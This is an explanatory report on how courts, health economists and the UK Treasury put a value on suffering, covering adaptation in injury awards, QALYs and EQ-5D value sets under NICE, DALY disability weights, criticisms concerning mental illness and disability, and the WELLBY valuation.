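These differences matter a great deal for a long-lasting injury. Suppose an injury lowers someone's happiness by 2 points and the person lives another 40 years. Without adaptation, the total loss is 2 × 40, or 80 point-years. If the person regains 40% of the loss after two years, the total is about 50. If the person recovers fully after two years, it is only 4. A jury that understood exactly how the plaintiff felt on the day of the trial could still misjudge the total loss by a factor of 20.

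Sunstein thought that people adapt well to the loss of some physical abilities but poorly to chronic pain, ringing in the ears, depression and anxiety. If he is right, juries that focus on visible injuries could award too much for a lost finger and too little for lasting distress.

Peter Ubel and George Loewenstein accept much of the evidence on adaptation but object to basing awards on feelings alone. A woman who can no longer walk has lost something important even if she is as cheerful as before, and most people would say she deserves compensation. An award that covers this loss will be larger than the value of her distress, so it can't be used to measure distress.

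John Bronsteen, Christopher Buccafusco and Jonathan Masur pointed out that lawsuits often take years, and a plaintiff who feels better by then may settle for less. Two plaintiffs who suffered equally at first could therefore settle for different amounts because one case took longer.

Taiwanese judges don't seem to take a consistent view on whether victims adapt to their injuries. If suffering lasts for life, younger victims should receive more for the same permanent injury because they will suffer for longer. Chang and colleagues found that age had no significant effect on awards in car accident cases, but that younger victims did receive more in malpractice cases. The researchers knew the victim's age in only 16 of the malpractice cases, so this difference may not mean much.

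### Proposals to make awards more consistent

The simplest proposal is a multiplier of medical costs, like Avraham's. The Taiwanese results give it some support, since medical costs predicted awards better than any other kind of financial loss. But awards there were only about 85% higher when medical costs were ten times as high, whereas a fixed multiplier would make them ten times as high. Medical costs also depend on who pays for health care. Taiwan's national insurance covers most treatment, so a victim there can claim for only part of what an uninsured American would have to pay for the same injury.

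A multiplier also gives plaintiffs a reason to run up bills. *Improving Jury Decisionmaking* (Geistfeld, 1996) summarizes a panel discussion in which one participant said that settlement talks in California typically start from three times the medical costs. Another described an insurance company that had stopped using this method because it encouraged plaintiffs to overstate their costs.

Courts could also tell juries what earlier plaintiffs received. Blumstein compares the current American system to asking someone to appraise a house without seeing what similar houses sold for. Sharing this information would give jurors the common unit that the two jurors in the earlier example lacked. In Japan, courts use published tables of awards, and most people in traffic disputes settle without a trial. But earlier awards may be wrong in the same direction. If plaintiffs' requests have pushed up awards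 for years, a table or statistical model based on those awards will push up new ones too.

The most detailed proposal is a schedule that Blumstein developed with Bovbjerg and Sloan. It would contain about 100 short descriptions of injuries, ten for each of ten levels of severity. The jury would first choose the level and then the description that best fits the plaintiff. It would see a range of amounts only after making both choices, so it couldn't choose a description just to reach a sum it already had in mind. The range would have a minimum and a maximum, with the middle half marked. An award within the middle half would normally stand, but the jury would have to justify anything higher or lower to the judge.

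This schedule fits the evidence on how jurors think. Jurors would mainly compare injuries, which they do fairly well, and they would be given the dollar scale they otherwise have to invent. But the schedule would cost more to set up than a multiplier, and Avraham notes that narrowing the range of awards doesn't make them correct. A legislature or a group of judges would have to choose the amounts, using past awards, research on what people pay to avoid risks, or their own judgment. If one of the descriptions were of a person who was humiliated but not physically hurt, the legislators or judges would still have to decide what the humiliation was worth.

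## How does health economics put anxiety and depression on the same scale as death?

Health economists ask the public, rather than judges or juries, how bad different states of health are. In long interviews, people say how many years of life they would give up to avoid a particular state. Their answers put severe anxiety, chronic pain and death on one scale, which health services use to decide which treatments to fund.

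### Adding years and health together

QALYs are years of life multiplied by a health value, so someone who lives for ten years at a value of 0.8 has 8 QALYs, the same as someone who lives for eight years in full health. A treatment can therefore add QALYs by lengthening life or by improving health. A cancer drug that gives a patient one more year in full health adds 1 QALY, and so does a therapy that raises a patient's health value from 0.7 to 0.9 for five years.

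Analysts then add QALYs across patients, normally counting each one equally. Maria and Tom disagreed about delay and had different amounts of money, but a year of full health counts the same for both of them. This convention assumes an answer to the ethical question of how to compare them. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) acknowledges that some critics doubt the interviews can justify comparing people in this way.

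### Describing a patient's health

An analyst first needs a description of the patient's health, which usually comes from the EQ-5D questionnaire. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities such as work and housework, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, the EQ-5D-5L, patients choose one of five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems. An older version, the EQ-5D-3L, has three levels.

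The answers to five questions, each with five levels, form a five-digit code for one of 3,125 possible states. Full health is 11111, and 11114 means severe anxiety or depression with no other problems. Because anxiety and depression share a question, the code doesn't show which the patient has.

Many people report at least a little anxiety or depression. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland*, analyzed a 2022 survey of 7,776 adults. About 54% reported some anxiety or depression, but only 8% called it severe or extreme. Among women aged 18 to 24, 80% reported some. The participants came from online panels, which may have pushed the figures up. When researchers interviewed 996 English adults face to face in 2012 and 2013, 24% reported some anxiety or depression.

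### Trading years of life for better health

The code describes a patient's health without valuing it. Interviewers find a value using the time trade-off. They ask a member of the public to imagine living for ten years in some state, such as 11114, and then dying. The alternative is a shorter life of *x* years in full health. The interviewer changes *x* until the person finds the two lives equally good.

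If *v* is the value of one year in a health state and a healthy year is worth 1, ten years in that state are worth 10 × *v* and *x* healthy years are worth *x*. If a person considers the two equally good, *v* = *x*/10. A person who considers seven healthy years as good as ten years of severe anxiety gives that state a value of 0.7.

This formula assumes that every year in the state is equally bad. Some people might put up with severe anxiety for two years but find ten unbearable, while others might get used to it. The formula also assumes that people care as much about distant years as about near ones. Someone who cares little about life nine years from now will easily give up the last year or two, and the formula will make the state look worse than the person thinks it is.

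Some people would rather die immediately than spend ten years in a very bad state. The basic task can't measure how much worse than death they consider that state, because *x* can't go below zero. In the composite time trade-off, the interviewer then switches to a second task. The person compares ten years of full health followed by ten years in the bad state with *x* years of full health alone. They can now give up some of the ten healthy years to avoid the bad ones.

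When the two lives are equally good, 10 + 10*v* = *x*, so *v* = (*x* − 10)/10. A person who would accept six healthy years to avoid the bad decade gives the state a value of −0.4. The lowest possible value is −1, which comes from someone who would give up all ten healthy years.

The interviewers who collected the first British values in the 1990s handled states worse than death differently. They asked people to choose between immediate death and a ten-year life that began in the bad state and ended with *x* years of full health. If a person found the two options equally good, the value of the bad state was *v* = −*x*/(10 − *x*). Needing five healthy years to make up for five bad ones implied a value of −1, and needing nine to make up for one implied −9. Because a few answers like −9 could dominate an average, the researchers rescaled the values to −*x*/10, which turned −9 into −0.9 and −1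 into −0.5. This limited the effect of extreme answers, but a state valued at −0.5 was no longer as far below death as a state valued at 0.5 was above it. Cheng and colleagues note that using different procedures above and below zero raised doubts about whether the two halves of the scale were comparable.

### Turning interviews into a value set

Nobody could value all 3,125 states in an interview, so Rowen and colleagues (2026) chose 102 of them for the current UK value set, published in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*. In 2023 they interviewed 1,200 adults from across the UK, 92% of them by video call, and each person valued ten states. The researchers then discarded any answers that participants said they would reconsider. The remaining answers gave thousands of values for about 3% of the states, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate values for the rest.

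The model estimates 20 numbers, called decrements, one for each level above "no problems" on each of the five questions. Suppose people on average valued 11112 at 0.95 and 11122 at 0.90. The only difference between these states is slight pain, which suggests a decrement of about 0.05 for it. The model combines many such comparisons to find the 20 decrements that best fit the answers. It also accounts for each person having given several answers.

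An analyst scores a state by starting at 1 and subtracting the decrements. On the new UK set, slight anxiety or depression subtracts 0.041 and slight pain 0.056, so a patient with both has a value of 0.903. In the interview's terms, the average person would give up about five months out of ten years to avoid slight anxiety or depression, and nearly seven months to avoid slight pain. The worst state, 55555, has a value of −0.567, so an extra year of life in that state reduces a patient's total QALYs.

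With simple subtraction, slight anxiety lowers the score by 0.041 whether or not the person is also in severe pain. In reality, pain could make anxiety much harder to bear, or it could dominate a person's life so much that a little anxiety hardly matters.

In an earlier value set for England, published in 2018, the decrements on the same five-level questionnaire rise with severity. The table compares this set with the 1990s one, which scores the three-level version. Each figure is the total decrement for someone with no other problem.

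| Level | Anxiety or depression, UK 1990s | Pain, UK 1990s | Anxiety or depression, England 2018 | Pain, England 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | no such level | no such level | 0.078 | 0.063 |
| Moderate | 0.152 | 0.204 | 0.104 | 0.084 |
| Severe | no such level | no such level | 0.285 | 0.276 |
| Extreme | 0.586 | 0.736 | 0.289 | 0.335 |

The steps between levels in the England set are very uneven. Moving from moderate to severe anxiety lowers the value of a health state by 0.181, but moving from severe to extreme lowers it by only 0.004. A questionnaire score that counted each level as one point would make these steps equal. The unevenness may reflect what people really think, or it may partly come from how they read the words "severe" and "extreme".

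No state in the table is worse than being dead, which has a value of zero. Even on the 1990s set, extreme anxiety or depression in an otherwise healthy person has a value of 0.414. Values fall below zero only when a person has several problems at once.

The England set is an imperfect guide to the new UK one. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to fund, declined to use the England set after a review criticized some of the interviews and the modeling, though those criticisms remain contested. When Cheng and colleagues scored the same people on both sets, those with at least one severe or extreme problem scored 0.060 lower on the new one. Pain accounted for 0.054 of that difference, so the two sets may be closer on severe anxiety than on severe pain, unless differences on the other questions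 cancelled out. Slight anxiety or depression counts as worse than slight pain in the England set, but as less bad in the new UK set.

### What changed from the 1990s

NICE switched to the new value set on 27 August 2026. Until then it had relied on the preferences of people interviewed in the early 1990s. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) argues for replacing them because the population, health care and public awareness of health had all changed since then, and interview methods had improved.

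The questions on anxiety or depression and on usual activities now carry more weight relative to the others, while those on mobility and self-care carry less. Pain still carries the most weight overall. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organization OHE, suggests that mental health treatments may benefit. But it warns that the new questionnaire and interview method could explain part of the change, so the change doesn't clearly show that the British public now takes mental suffering more seriously.

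A larger relative weight also doesn't guarantee a larger decrement, because the whole scale has shifted. Biz, Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, calculated that the average value across all possible states rose from 0.137 on the old set to 0.322 on the new one, though the worst states have about the same value on both. As a result, treatments that improve life without lengthening it have tended to look less cost-effective.

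The old set also subtracted a single extra 0.269 if a person had one or more extreme problems. Extreme anxiety therefore lowered an otherwise healthy person's score by 0.586, but lowered the score of someone who already had extreme pain by only a further 0.236. The new set has no such penalty.

### A worked example

Suppose a new medicine reduces a patient's anxiety from severe to slight for two years, after which the patient would have recovered anyway. On the England set, their health value rises from 0.715 to 0.922, a gain of 0.207 QALYs a year, or 0.414 over the two years. NICE would use the new UK set instead, and it would count the second year's gain slightly less because it gives less weight to later costs and benefits.

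Suppose the medicine costs the NHS £12,000 more than existing care, after subtracting any savings elsewhere. The cost per QALY is £12,000 ÷ 0.414, or about £29,000. NICE compares this figure with its cost-effectiveness threshold, the most it will normally accept for one extra QALY, which is £25,000 to £35,000 for new medicines. This range took effect in April 2026, after the government decided on the first increase since NICE began 26 years earlier.

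At £29,000 per QALY, the medicine falls inside the range, so the decision would depend on other factors, such as how certain the evidence is. If the extra cost were below £10,350, the medicine would cost less than £25,000 per QALY and NICE would probably recommend it. If the extra cost were above £14,490, the medicine would cost more than £35,000 per QALY and the manufacturer would probably have to lower the price.

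The cost per QALY depends on how much the average patient improves. If the medicine worked for only half of those who took it, the average gain would be 0.207 QALYs and the cost per QALY would double to about £58,000. Severe anxiety also often keeps people from working or seeing friends, so the anxiety question alone can leave out much of a treatment's benefit. If the medicine also reduced a patient's problems with usual activities from severe to slight, the England set would add another 0.112 a year. The total gain would then be 0.638 QALYs, at about £18,800 each.

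NICE can also multiply QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for very severe conditions. One way for a condition to qualify is if patients would lose at least 12 QALYs to it over the rest of their lives. Severe anxiety alone takes away 0.285 QALYs a year, so it would take 42 years to reach that threshold, or longer if later years count for less. The two-year illness in the example falls far short of it.

A talking therapy could face a different threshold. When NICE adopted the new range, it applied only to medicines and other technologies that go through a formal appraisal. It did not apply to NICE's clinical guidelines, which cover many psychological treatments and had used £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. The lower range would matter little for an inexpensive therapy, because a £1,000 course that produced the same 0.414 QALYs would cost about £2,400 per QALY.

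The threshold and the value set together imply an exchange rate between distress and money. On the England set, preventing a year of severe anxiety is worth 0.285 × £25,000 to 0.285 × £35,000, or about £7,100 to £10,000. The government can change this rate by changing the threshold, even if nobody's suffering has changed. The value set also implies an exchange rate between distress and life, which comes from the interviews. Preventing a year of severe anxiety for seven people counts about as much as giving one person two more years in full health.

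### How global health researchers weigh the same conditions

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people lose to each disease around the world, uses a related unit called the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life. Researchers multiply each year people spend ill by a disability weight, then add the years people lose by dying early. The weights run in the opposite direction from the QALY scale, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as being dead, so no state can count as worse than dead.

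To produce the weights, researchers led by Joshua Salomon surveyed more than 60,000 people in countries including Bangladesh, Peru, Tanzania and the United States. They described two people with different health problems and asked which person was healthier. The two conditions were probably far apart in severity if 95% of respondents picked the same person, and close together if only 55% did. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate the differences in severity between conditions from many such comparisons.

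Paired comparisons don't show where death belongs on the scale, so the researchers also asked some respondents to compare two health programs. One would prevent 1,000 people from getting a rapidly fatal illness, and the other would prevent a larger number from getting a lifelong but nonfatal one. If someone thought preventing 2,000 cases of the nonfatal illness was as good as preventing the 1,000 deaths, that answer would imply a weight of 0.5 for the nonfatal illness. The researchers used these answers to place all the conditions between full health and death.

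Salomon's team published these weights in 2015, and later rounds of the study have continued to use them:

| Severity | Anxiety disorder | Major depression |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.030 | 0.145 |
| Moderate | 0.133 | 0.396 |
| Severe | 0.523 | 0.658 |

Severe depression has a higher weight than a treated spinal cord injury at the neck (0.589), and severe anxiety has a higher weight than metastatic cancer (0.451). These rankings depend heavily on how the conditions are described. The person described as having severe anxiety has lost pleasure in life and thinks about suicide, which is much worse than what many people would mean by ticking "severe" on the EQ-5D.

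The survey question also asked who was healthier, not whose life was worse or who was suffering more. Respondents could reasonably judge a blind person less healthy than a mildly depressed one while thinking the depressed person was suffering more. The study covers only diseases and injuries, so grief itself has no disability weight. On the EQ-5D, by contrast, a grieving widow can report severe anxiety or depression without having any disorder, and her health value will fall.

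## What do critics say QALYs get wrong about mental suffering?

A grieving widow and a patient who hears threatening voices must report their distress on the same question in the EQ-5D, and critics doubt that one question is enough. They also object to having people who have never had a mental illness judge how bad it is, and to what QALY calculations imply for people with lasting disabilities.

### Does the questionnaire detect the suffering?

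Researchers usually check the EQ-5D by comparing patients' scores on it with their scores on a clinical questionnaire. The two agree fairly well for common conditions. *Validity and responsiveness of the EQ-5D in assessing and valuing health status* reports on 389 patients with anxiety disorders, whose EQ-5D scores correlated above 0.5 with standard anxiety and depression scales (1 would be perfect agreement).

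The results for psychosis are weaker. *Is the EQ-5D fit for purpose in mental health?* (Brazier, 2010) discusses a large Finnish survey in which people with schizophrenia had lower EQ-5D scores than people without psychosis. After the researchers adjusted for depression, the difference was no longer statistically significant, although it remained significant on another general health questionnaire. The EQ-5D may therefore have picked up the low mood that often accompanies schizophrenia but little of the fear and stigma. If so, a drug that stopped a patient's delusions without lifting their mood would be credited with few QALYs. Brazier did not consider this proof that the EQ-5D is invalid, because there is no perfect measure of quality of life to test it against.

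Later evidence is mixed. Sonntag, König and Konnopka (2015), in *The responsiveness of the EQ-5D and time trade-off scores*, followed 502 patients with schizophrenia, mood disorders or alcohol addiction for 14 months. Among patients with schizophrenia whose symptoms had clearly improved, EQ-5D scores calculated with British values rose by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large change, though this rise could still have come mainly through improved mood.

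The EQ-5D barely detects some kinds of suffering. *Moving beyond global scores* studied people in specialized mental health treatment and found that anger, substance use, restrictive eating and sexual problems correlated only weakly with all five EQ-5D questions. The EQ-5D's designers chose its content from published research and expert judgment, and Brazier warns that such content might not reflect what matters to patients. The EQ-5D also has no question about shame or humiliation, so a humiliated person can report the experience only as anxiety or depression.

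Combining anxiety and depression in one question causes a further problem. *Understanding the composite dimensions of the EQ-5D* (McDonald, Mullett and Tsuchiya, 2020) examined it in two online surveys. In one, 1,415 people described their own health, now and at its worst. In the other, 1,007 people chose between imaginary lives that differed in health and length. Some participants saw the usual combined question, some saw only anxiety or only depression, and some saw the two as separate questions.

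The EQ-5D asks about anxiety and depression in a single question. People describing their own health mostly reported whichever was worse, while people valuing imaginary lives treated the question as describing something between the two. A patient with both conditions can therefore tick the same box as a patient with anxiety alone and receive the same health value. When the two conditions appeared separately, depression lowered the value of a life by 0.26 and anxiety of the same severity by 0.122, so having both lowered it by 0.382, which is more than the combined question did. McDonald and colleagues conclude that the EQ-5D probably undervalues depression, and undervalues having both conditions even more.

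An earlier experiment by McDonald and Mullett found that splitting a question into several makes people give its subject more weight. People seem to spread their attention fairly evenly over whatever items they see. If the EQ-5D were revised to ask separately about anxiety, depression and humiliation, the public would probably value mental suffering more highly, but part of the increase would come from the layout of the form.

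Another option is the Recovering Quality of Life measure (ReQoL), a questionnaire designed for mental health. It covers themes that mental health patients identified as central to recovery, such as hope, belonging and how they see themselves. Seven of its questions, six on mental health and one on physical health, have their own UK value set, so analysts can use them to calculate QALYs. *Psychometric assessment of EQ-5D-5L and ReQoL measures* (Franklin, Enrique and colleagues, 2021) compared the ReQoL with the EQ-5D in a trial of online cognitive behavioral therapy. The trial randomly assigned 361 NHS patients with depression or anxiety to the therapy or to an eight-week waiting list.

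| | EQ-5D (England 2018 values) | ReQoL |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with severity of depression | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Correlation with severity of anxiety | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Average improvement after eight weeks of therapy, in standard deviations | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The ReQoL was better than the EQ-5D at separating patients by how depressed they were. Moderately depressed patients had a slightly higher average EQ-5D value than mildly depressed ones. But ReQoL scores changed much less as patients recovered, and QALY gains depend on that change. Neither questionnaire was clearly better for a group in which more than a third had both a depressive and an anxiety disorder.

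A patient's illness can also distress the relatives who care for them, but QALY calculations include this distress only if analysts add it. A review cited by NICE found that only 4% of NICE's standard appraisals had included carers' quality of life by 2022.

### Should the public or patients set the values?

Most people interviewed for a value set have to imagine the health states they judge. For physical illness, patients usually give higher values than the public does, especially for their own health, partly because they have adapted. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* points to some evidence that mental illness is an exception. People who have had mental health problems tend to give them more weight, relative to physical problems, than the public does.

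In *Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states*, about 45,000 people valued their own current health, partly with a time trade-off. Almost every kind of problem lowered these values less than it lowered the values the British public gave to imaginary health states in the 1990s. But of the five kinds of problem, anxiety or depression lowered the Swedish values most, whereas pain had the largest effect in the British study. *Relative importance of the EQ-5D five dimensions among patients with chronic diseases* reports a similar pattern in South Korea, where patients considered anxiety, depression and pain more serious than difficulties with self-care or usual activities. The Korean public had ranked the problems differently.

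Whether a health service uses the public's values or patients' values could change which treatments it funds. Suppose the public gives a value of 0.6 to being unable to walk far and 0.7 to severe depression, while patients give 0.8 and 0.5. Using the public's values, relieving the walking problem for a year gains 0.4 QALYs and relieving the depression for a year gains 0.3. Using the patients' values, the gains are 0.2 and 0.5.

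Some of the gap between patients' and the public's values may come from the survey method. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* cites a meta-analysis in which the two groups gave almost identical values overall when both judged the same imaginary health states. Patients gave higher values when they judged their own health. A patient rating her own health knows about her job, her friends and the ways she copes, which a short description such as "severely anxious or depressed" leaves out. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, likewise suspected that most of the reported differences came from how researchers had measured the values.

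The usual argument for using the public's values is that the public pays for the health service and anyone may fall ill. A representative sample also has no special interest in one disease. Cooper, in *Better data for better decisions*, explains on NICE's behalf that a value set should show what society considers important about health. Sweden's guidelines instead recommend values from people living in the health state, on the view that they know what it is like.

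Patients who have adapted to paralysis by expecting less from life may give it a high value, which makes a cure look less worthwhile. Depressed patients could instead give their condition too low a value. Time trade-off answers depend on how much someone wants to go on living, and severe depression can take that wish away, so a low value may partly be a symptom of the illness. People who have recovered know what both illness and health are like, but they have to rely on memory to judge the illness.

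### How a new value set can shrink the benefit of treatment

The trial of online therapy shows how much the result can depend on the method. In *Estimating Cost-Effectiveness Using Alternative Preference-Based Scores and Within-Trial Methods*, Franklin, Hunter and colleagues (2022) calculated the probability that the therapy cost less than £30,000 per QALY over its first eight weeks. It was 64.3% with EQ-5D answers converted to the 1990s values and 6% with the ReQoL. Some of that difference came from how they handled missing answers and differences between the groups at the start. But the questionnaires also gave conflicting results. On the ReQoL, patients on the waiting list improved more on average than those who received the therapy, while the EQ-5D and the clinical scales for depression and anxiety favored the therapy.

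Changing only the value set can matter almost as much. Before NICE adopted the new UK values, Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 of its decisions from 2016 to 2024. They obtained the original economic models, converted the old health values to the new set and changed nothing else.

| Type of treatment | Decisions | Average change in QALYs gained | Average change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
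| Cancer drugs | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Other treatments that extend life | 11 | Up in 7, down in 4 | Down in 7, up in 4 |
| Other treatments that only improve quality of life | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% |

The new set tends to raise low health values more than high ones. Suppose the old set values a patient's health at 0.50 without treatment and 0.80 with it, and the new set values it at 0.68 and 0.87. The treatment's benefit falls from 0.30 to 0.19 QALYs a year, but keeping an untreated patient alive for another year is now worth 0.68 QALYs instead of 0.50. The change favors cancer drugs because most of their benefit is extra life.

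These losses can occur even though anxiety and depression now carry more weight relative to the other questions, partly because the new set dropped the old penalty for extreme problems. Extreme anxiety lowered the old score by 0.586 with that penalty and 0.317 without it. If the new figure were 0.400, anxiety would count for more than before, excluding the penalty, but relieving it would gain less in total. The gain from curing mild problems can also be smaller. The old set had no values between 0.883 and 1, so curing a patient's last remaining problem always gained at least 0.117. On the new set, curing slight anxiety gains 0.041.

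A 37.5% cut in QALYs raises the cost per QALY by 60%. A treatment that cost £20,000 per QALY would now cost £32,000, moving it from well below NICE's threshold range to near the top.

However, none of the 11 quality-of-life decisions was about depression or anxiety. They covered conditions such as migraine, psoriasis, ulcerative colitis and sleep apnea. NICE cautions that the effect depends on which problems a treatment relieves, so the extra weight on anxiety and depression could make the loss smaller for psychiatric treatments. It also expects little harm to patients' access to medicines, because a modest price cut could often make a drug cost-effective again. The price of a talking therapy is harder to cut because most of its cost is staff time, but the cheapest therapies would still be well below the cost-effectiveness threshold.

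In August 2026, NICE began using the new set of values in both its medicine appraisals and its clinical guidelines. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) gives the response of the ABPI, the British drug industry's trade body, which had done its own review of 71 appraisals. The ABPI warned that patients could lose access to some medicines and wants further safeguards if that happens. Under the plan NICE put out for consultation in April, the new values apply only to evaluations that start after the change, and past recommendations stand.

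A health service that follows these values may still not spend money as the public wants. In the interviews, people traded years of their own lives against their own health. OHE points out that when researchers ask how the health service should treat people near the end of life, many respondents would rather improve patients' quality of life than extend their lives. The new value set shifts spending toward extending life. People can consistently hold both views, because what they would choose for themselves can differ from what they think a public service owes to others.

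### Do QALYs devalue disabled people's lives?

A drug that gives patients ten more years of life produces 10 QALYs for each patient in full health, but only 6 for each patient with a lifelong disability whose health is valued at 0.6. If the drug costs the same for everyone, saving a disabled patient looks like worse value for money, purely because of a disability the drug was never meant to cure. Disability organizations regard this as discrimination, and the objection applies to chronic depression as much as to paralysis.

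U.S. law largely reflects the objection that QALYs discriminate against disabled people. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to ration care for poor patients, partly because it relied on public ratings of quality of life that could discriminate against disabled people. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. Since 2022, officials who negotiate Medicare drug prices have been barred from using research in a way that treats extending a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person's life as less valuable. A 2024 federal rule similarly bars organizations that receive federal health funding from using such a measure to deny or limit treatment.

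Defenders of the QALY reply that without values for quality of life, a health service would have little reason to pay for treatments for distress. Therapy for anxiety, for example, rarely lengthens anyone's life.

But the same number sets the value of both relieving a condition and extending a life with it. If the value of a year with severe depression fell from 0.7 to 0.4, curing it for a year would be worth 0.6 QALYs instead of 0.3, but heart surgery that gave a severely depressed patient one more year would be worth 0.4 QALYs instead of 0.7. Campaigners who persuaded the public that depression is worse than people think would therefore strengthen the case for treating it, but weaken the case for saving depressed patients from other illnesses.

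The new UK values have the reverse effect, giving more weight to extending the life of someone in poor health and less to relieving the poor health. NICE's *Modular update* (2026), its equality assessment of the change, accepts that this will probably have "a disproportionate adverse impact" on disabled people whose treatments improve their lives without extending them. Other disabled people are likely to benefit, including people with cancer, which UK law classes as a disability. As a safeguard, NICE plans to tell its committees who may lose out and remind them that they can accept other questionnaires where the EQ-5D works badly.

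NICE also responds to the charge of unfairness by giving extra weight to treatments for very severe conditions, but this does little for most mental illness. A condition usually qualifies by taking away at least 85% of the QALYs a patient could otherwise expect. If people of the same age have an average health value of 0.85, a depressed patient with a normal life expectancy would qualify this way only if their own value stayed below about 0.13 for life. Conditions that kill people early qualify much more easily.

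The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American nonprofit that assesses drug prices, has tried to separate the two uses of the number. Alongside QALYs, it reports a measure called equal value of life years gained, which counts every added year at about 0.85, whatever the patient's health. Improvements during years the patient would have lived anyway still count as they do in a QALY. Ten extra years are then worth 8.5 for both the disabled patients and the healthy ones. However, the measure also counts ten extra years of severe depression the same as ten extra years in good spirits, so distress during added years has no weight.

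## Can people's own reports of how they feel be used instead?

QALYs depend on members of the public imagining how bad an illness would be. Researchers can avoid this by asking people how their own lives are going, then using statistics to work out what raises or lowers their answers. The method isn't limited to health, so it can also cover grief, loneliness or humiliation.

Since 2011, the UK's Office for National Statistics has asked a large sample of adults, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). A WELLBY is one point on this scale for one person for one year, so a program that raised 100 people's answers by half a point for two years would produce 100 WELLBYs.

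HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) explains that analysts estimate how life satisfaction varies with experiences such as losing a job or living with a noisy road, holding other factors constant. They don't ask people how much an experience has affected them, and the estimates are based on what has happened to people rather than on their predictions. World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report* (2026) reports that becoming widowed or unemployed is associated with an average drop of 0.7 points. Such comparisons can still mislead, since unhappy people may be more likely to lose their jobs. The Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, therefore wants evidence of cause and effect before analysts put a price on a change.

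### Life satisfaction and short-lived distress

A question about life as a whole is badly suited to measuring a weekend of fear. If an interviewer reached the patient with the worrying test result a month later, the patient would probably report the same life satisfaction as before. The official survey also includes the question "Overall, how anxious did you feel yesterday?", according to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021). But if the patient's anxiety rose from 2 to 8 for three days, an interviewer calling on a random day of the year would have about a 1 in 120 chance of detecting the rise. Averaged over the year, the increase is only 0.05 points, which most surveys are too small to detect.

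Experience sampling is better at catching short episodes. An app prompts people at random moments to report how they feel right then. With six prompts a day, the patient would give about 18 readings over the three days, enough to show the fear rising and fading. But answering so often is a burden, and people may ignore the prompts when they are most upset. The method can also miss harms that change how people see their lives without making them feel bad at each moment. A worker who lost a promotion through discrimination might feel fine at most of the prompts and still be less satisfied with her life for years.

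The result can depend heavily on the period a question covers. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, held a workshop in March 2026 where the economist Ori Heffetz discussed this. According to its *Workshop Summary* (2026), he said that an intervention may barely change people's view of their whole lives but greatly change their view of the past week, and that the estimated effects sometimes differ tenfold.

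Choosing between the questions also means choosing what counts as well-being. Caspar Kaiser, an economist at the same workshop, described life satisfaction as roughly a measure of whether people are getting what they want from life overall. Someone who thinks only pleasant and unpleasant feelings matter would prefer the momentary readings. The UK government's official price applies only to life satisfaction, so a developer who measured anxiety with an app would still need a way to convert anxiety scores into life satisfaction scores.

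### How the Treasury arrived at £13,000

The Treasury values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) derives the two ends of the range separately.

The lower figure comes from the value the government places on a QALY, which was £60,000 in 2014 prices and £70,158 after adjusting for inflation and economic growth to 2019. People with no health problems report an average life satisfaction of about 8, and the Treasury assumes that a life at 1 is no better than being dead. One QALY, the difference between full health and death for a year, is then worth 7 WELLBYs (8 − 1). Dividing £70,158 by 7 gives £10,023 per WELLBY.

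The upper figure comes from a survey experiment by the economist Daniel Fujiwara, in which 282 people each made ten choices between two options. He used their choices to estimate how life satisfaction rises with income. On a 0 to 10 scale, the Treasury writes the relationship as:

life satisfaction = a constant + 1.96 × ln(income) + other factors

Because of the logarithm, an extra pound matters less to someone with a higher income. At an income of *M* pounds, one more pound adds 1.96/*M* points, so one point is worth *M*/1.96 pounds. Average earnings in 2019 were £30,673, which gives about £15,600. The Treasury rounds this to £16,000 and takes the midpoint between that and £10,000.

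Fujiwara's original estimate was 1.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. The Treasury converted it to an 11-point scale by multiplying it by 11/7, the ratio of the number of answer options. Using the ratio of the scales' lengths, 10/6, would give about £14,700 instead of £15,600, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties.

The value of a WELLBY, one point of life satisfaction for one year, depends heavily on how strongly income affects life satisfaction. A study of Swedish lottery winners found a long-run coefficient of 0.35 to 0.50 instead of 1.96. At 0.35, a WELLBY would be worth around £80,000, more than the Treasury's value for an entire year of life. The Treasury preferred the choice experiment partly because lottery winners don't have to give anything up, and these values are usually meant to show what people would pay. It also wanted the WELLBY to be consistent with existing government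 values. That makes sense for comparing public projects, but it means the £13,000 figure isn't independent evidence that the QALY value is right. One result from outside the derivation is close to the lower figure. It found that a one-off income loss of about £9,000, or £10,246 in 2019 prices, lowered life satisfaction by one point for a year.

The Treasury puts the same price on a point of satisfaction whatever a person's income. A gain of 0.7 points for one person counts the same as a gain of 0.1 points for each of seven people, and people who start with very low satisfaction get no extra weight. For changes larger than half a point, analysts should run a second calculation that accounts for money mattering more to poorer people.

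At £13,000 per point of life satisfaction per year, a widow whose life satisfaction falls by 0.7 points for a year has suffered a loss worth £9,100. The calculation doesn't require her to have a diagnosis.

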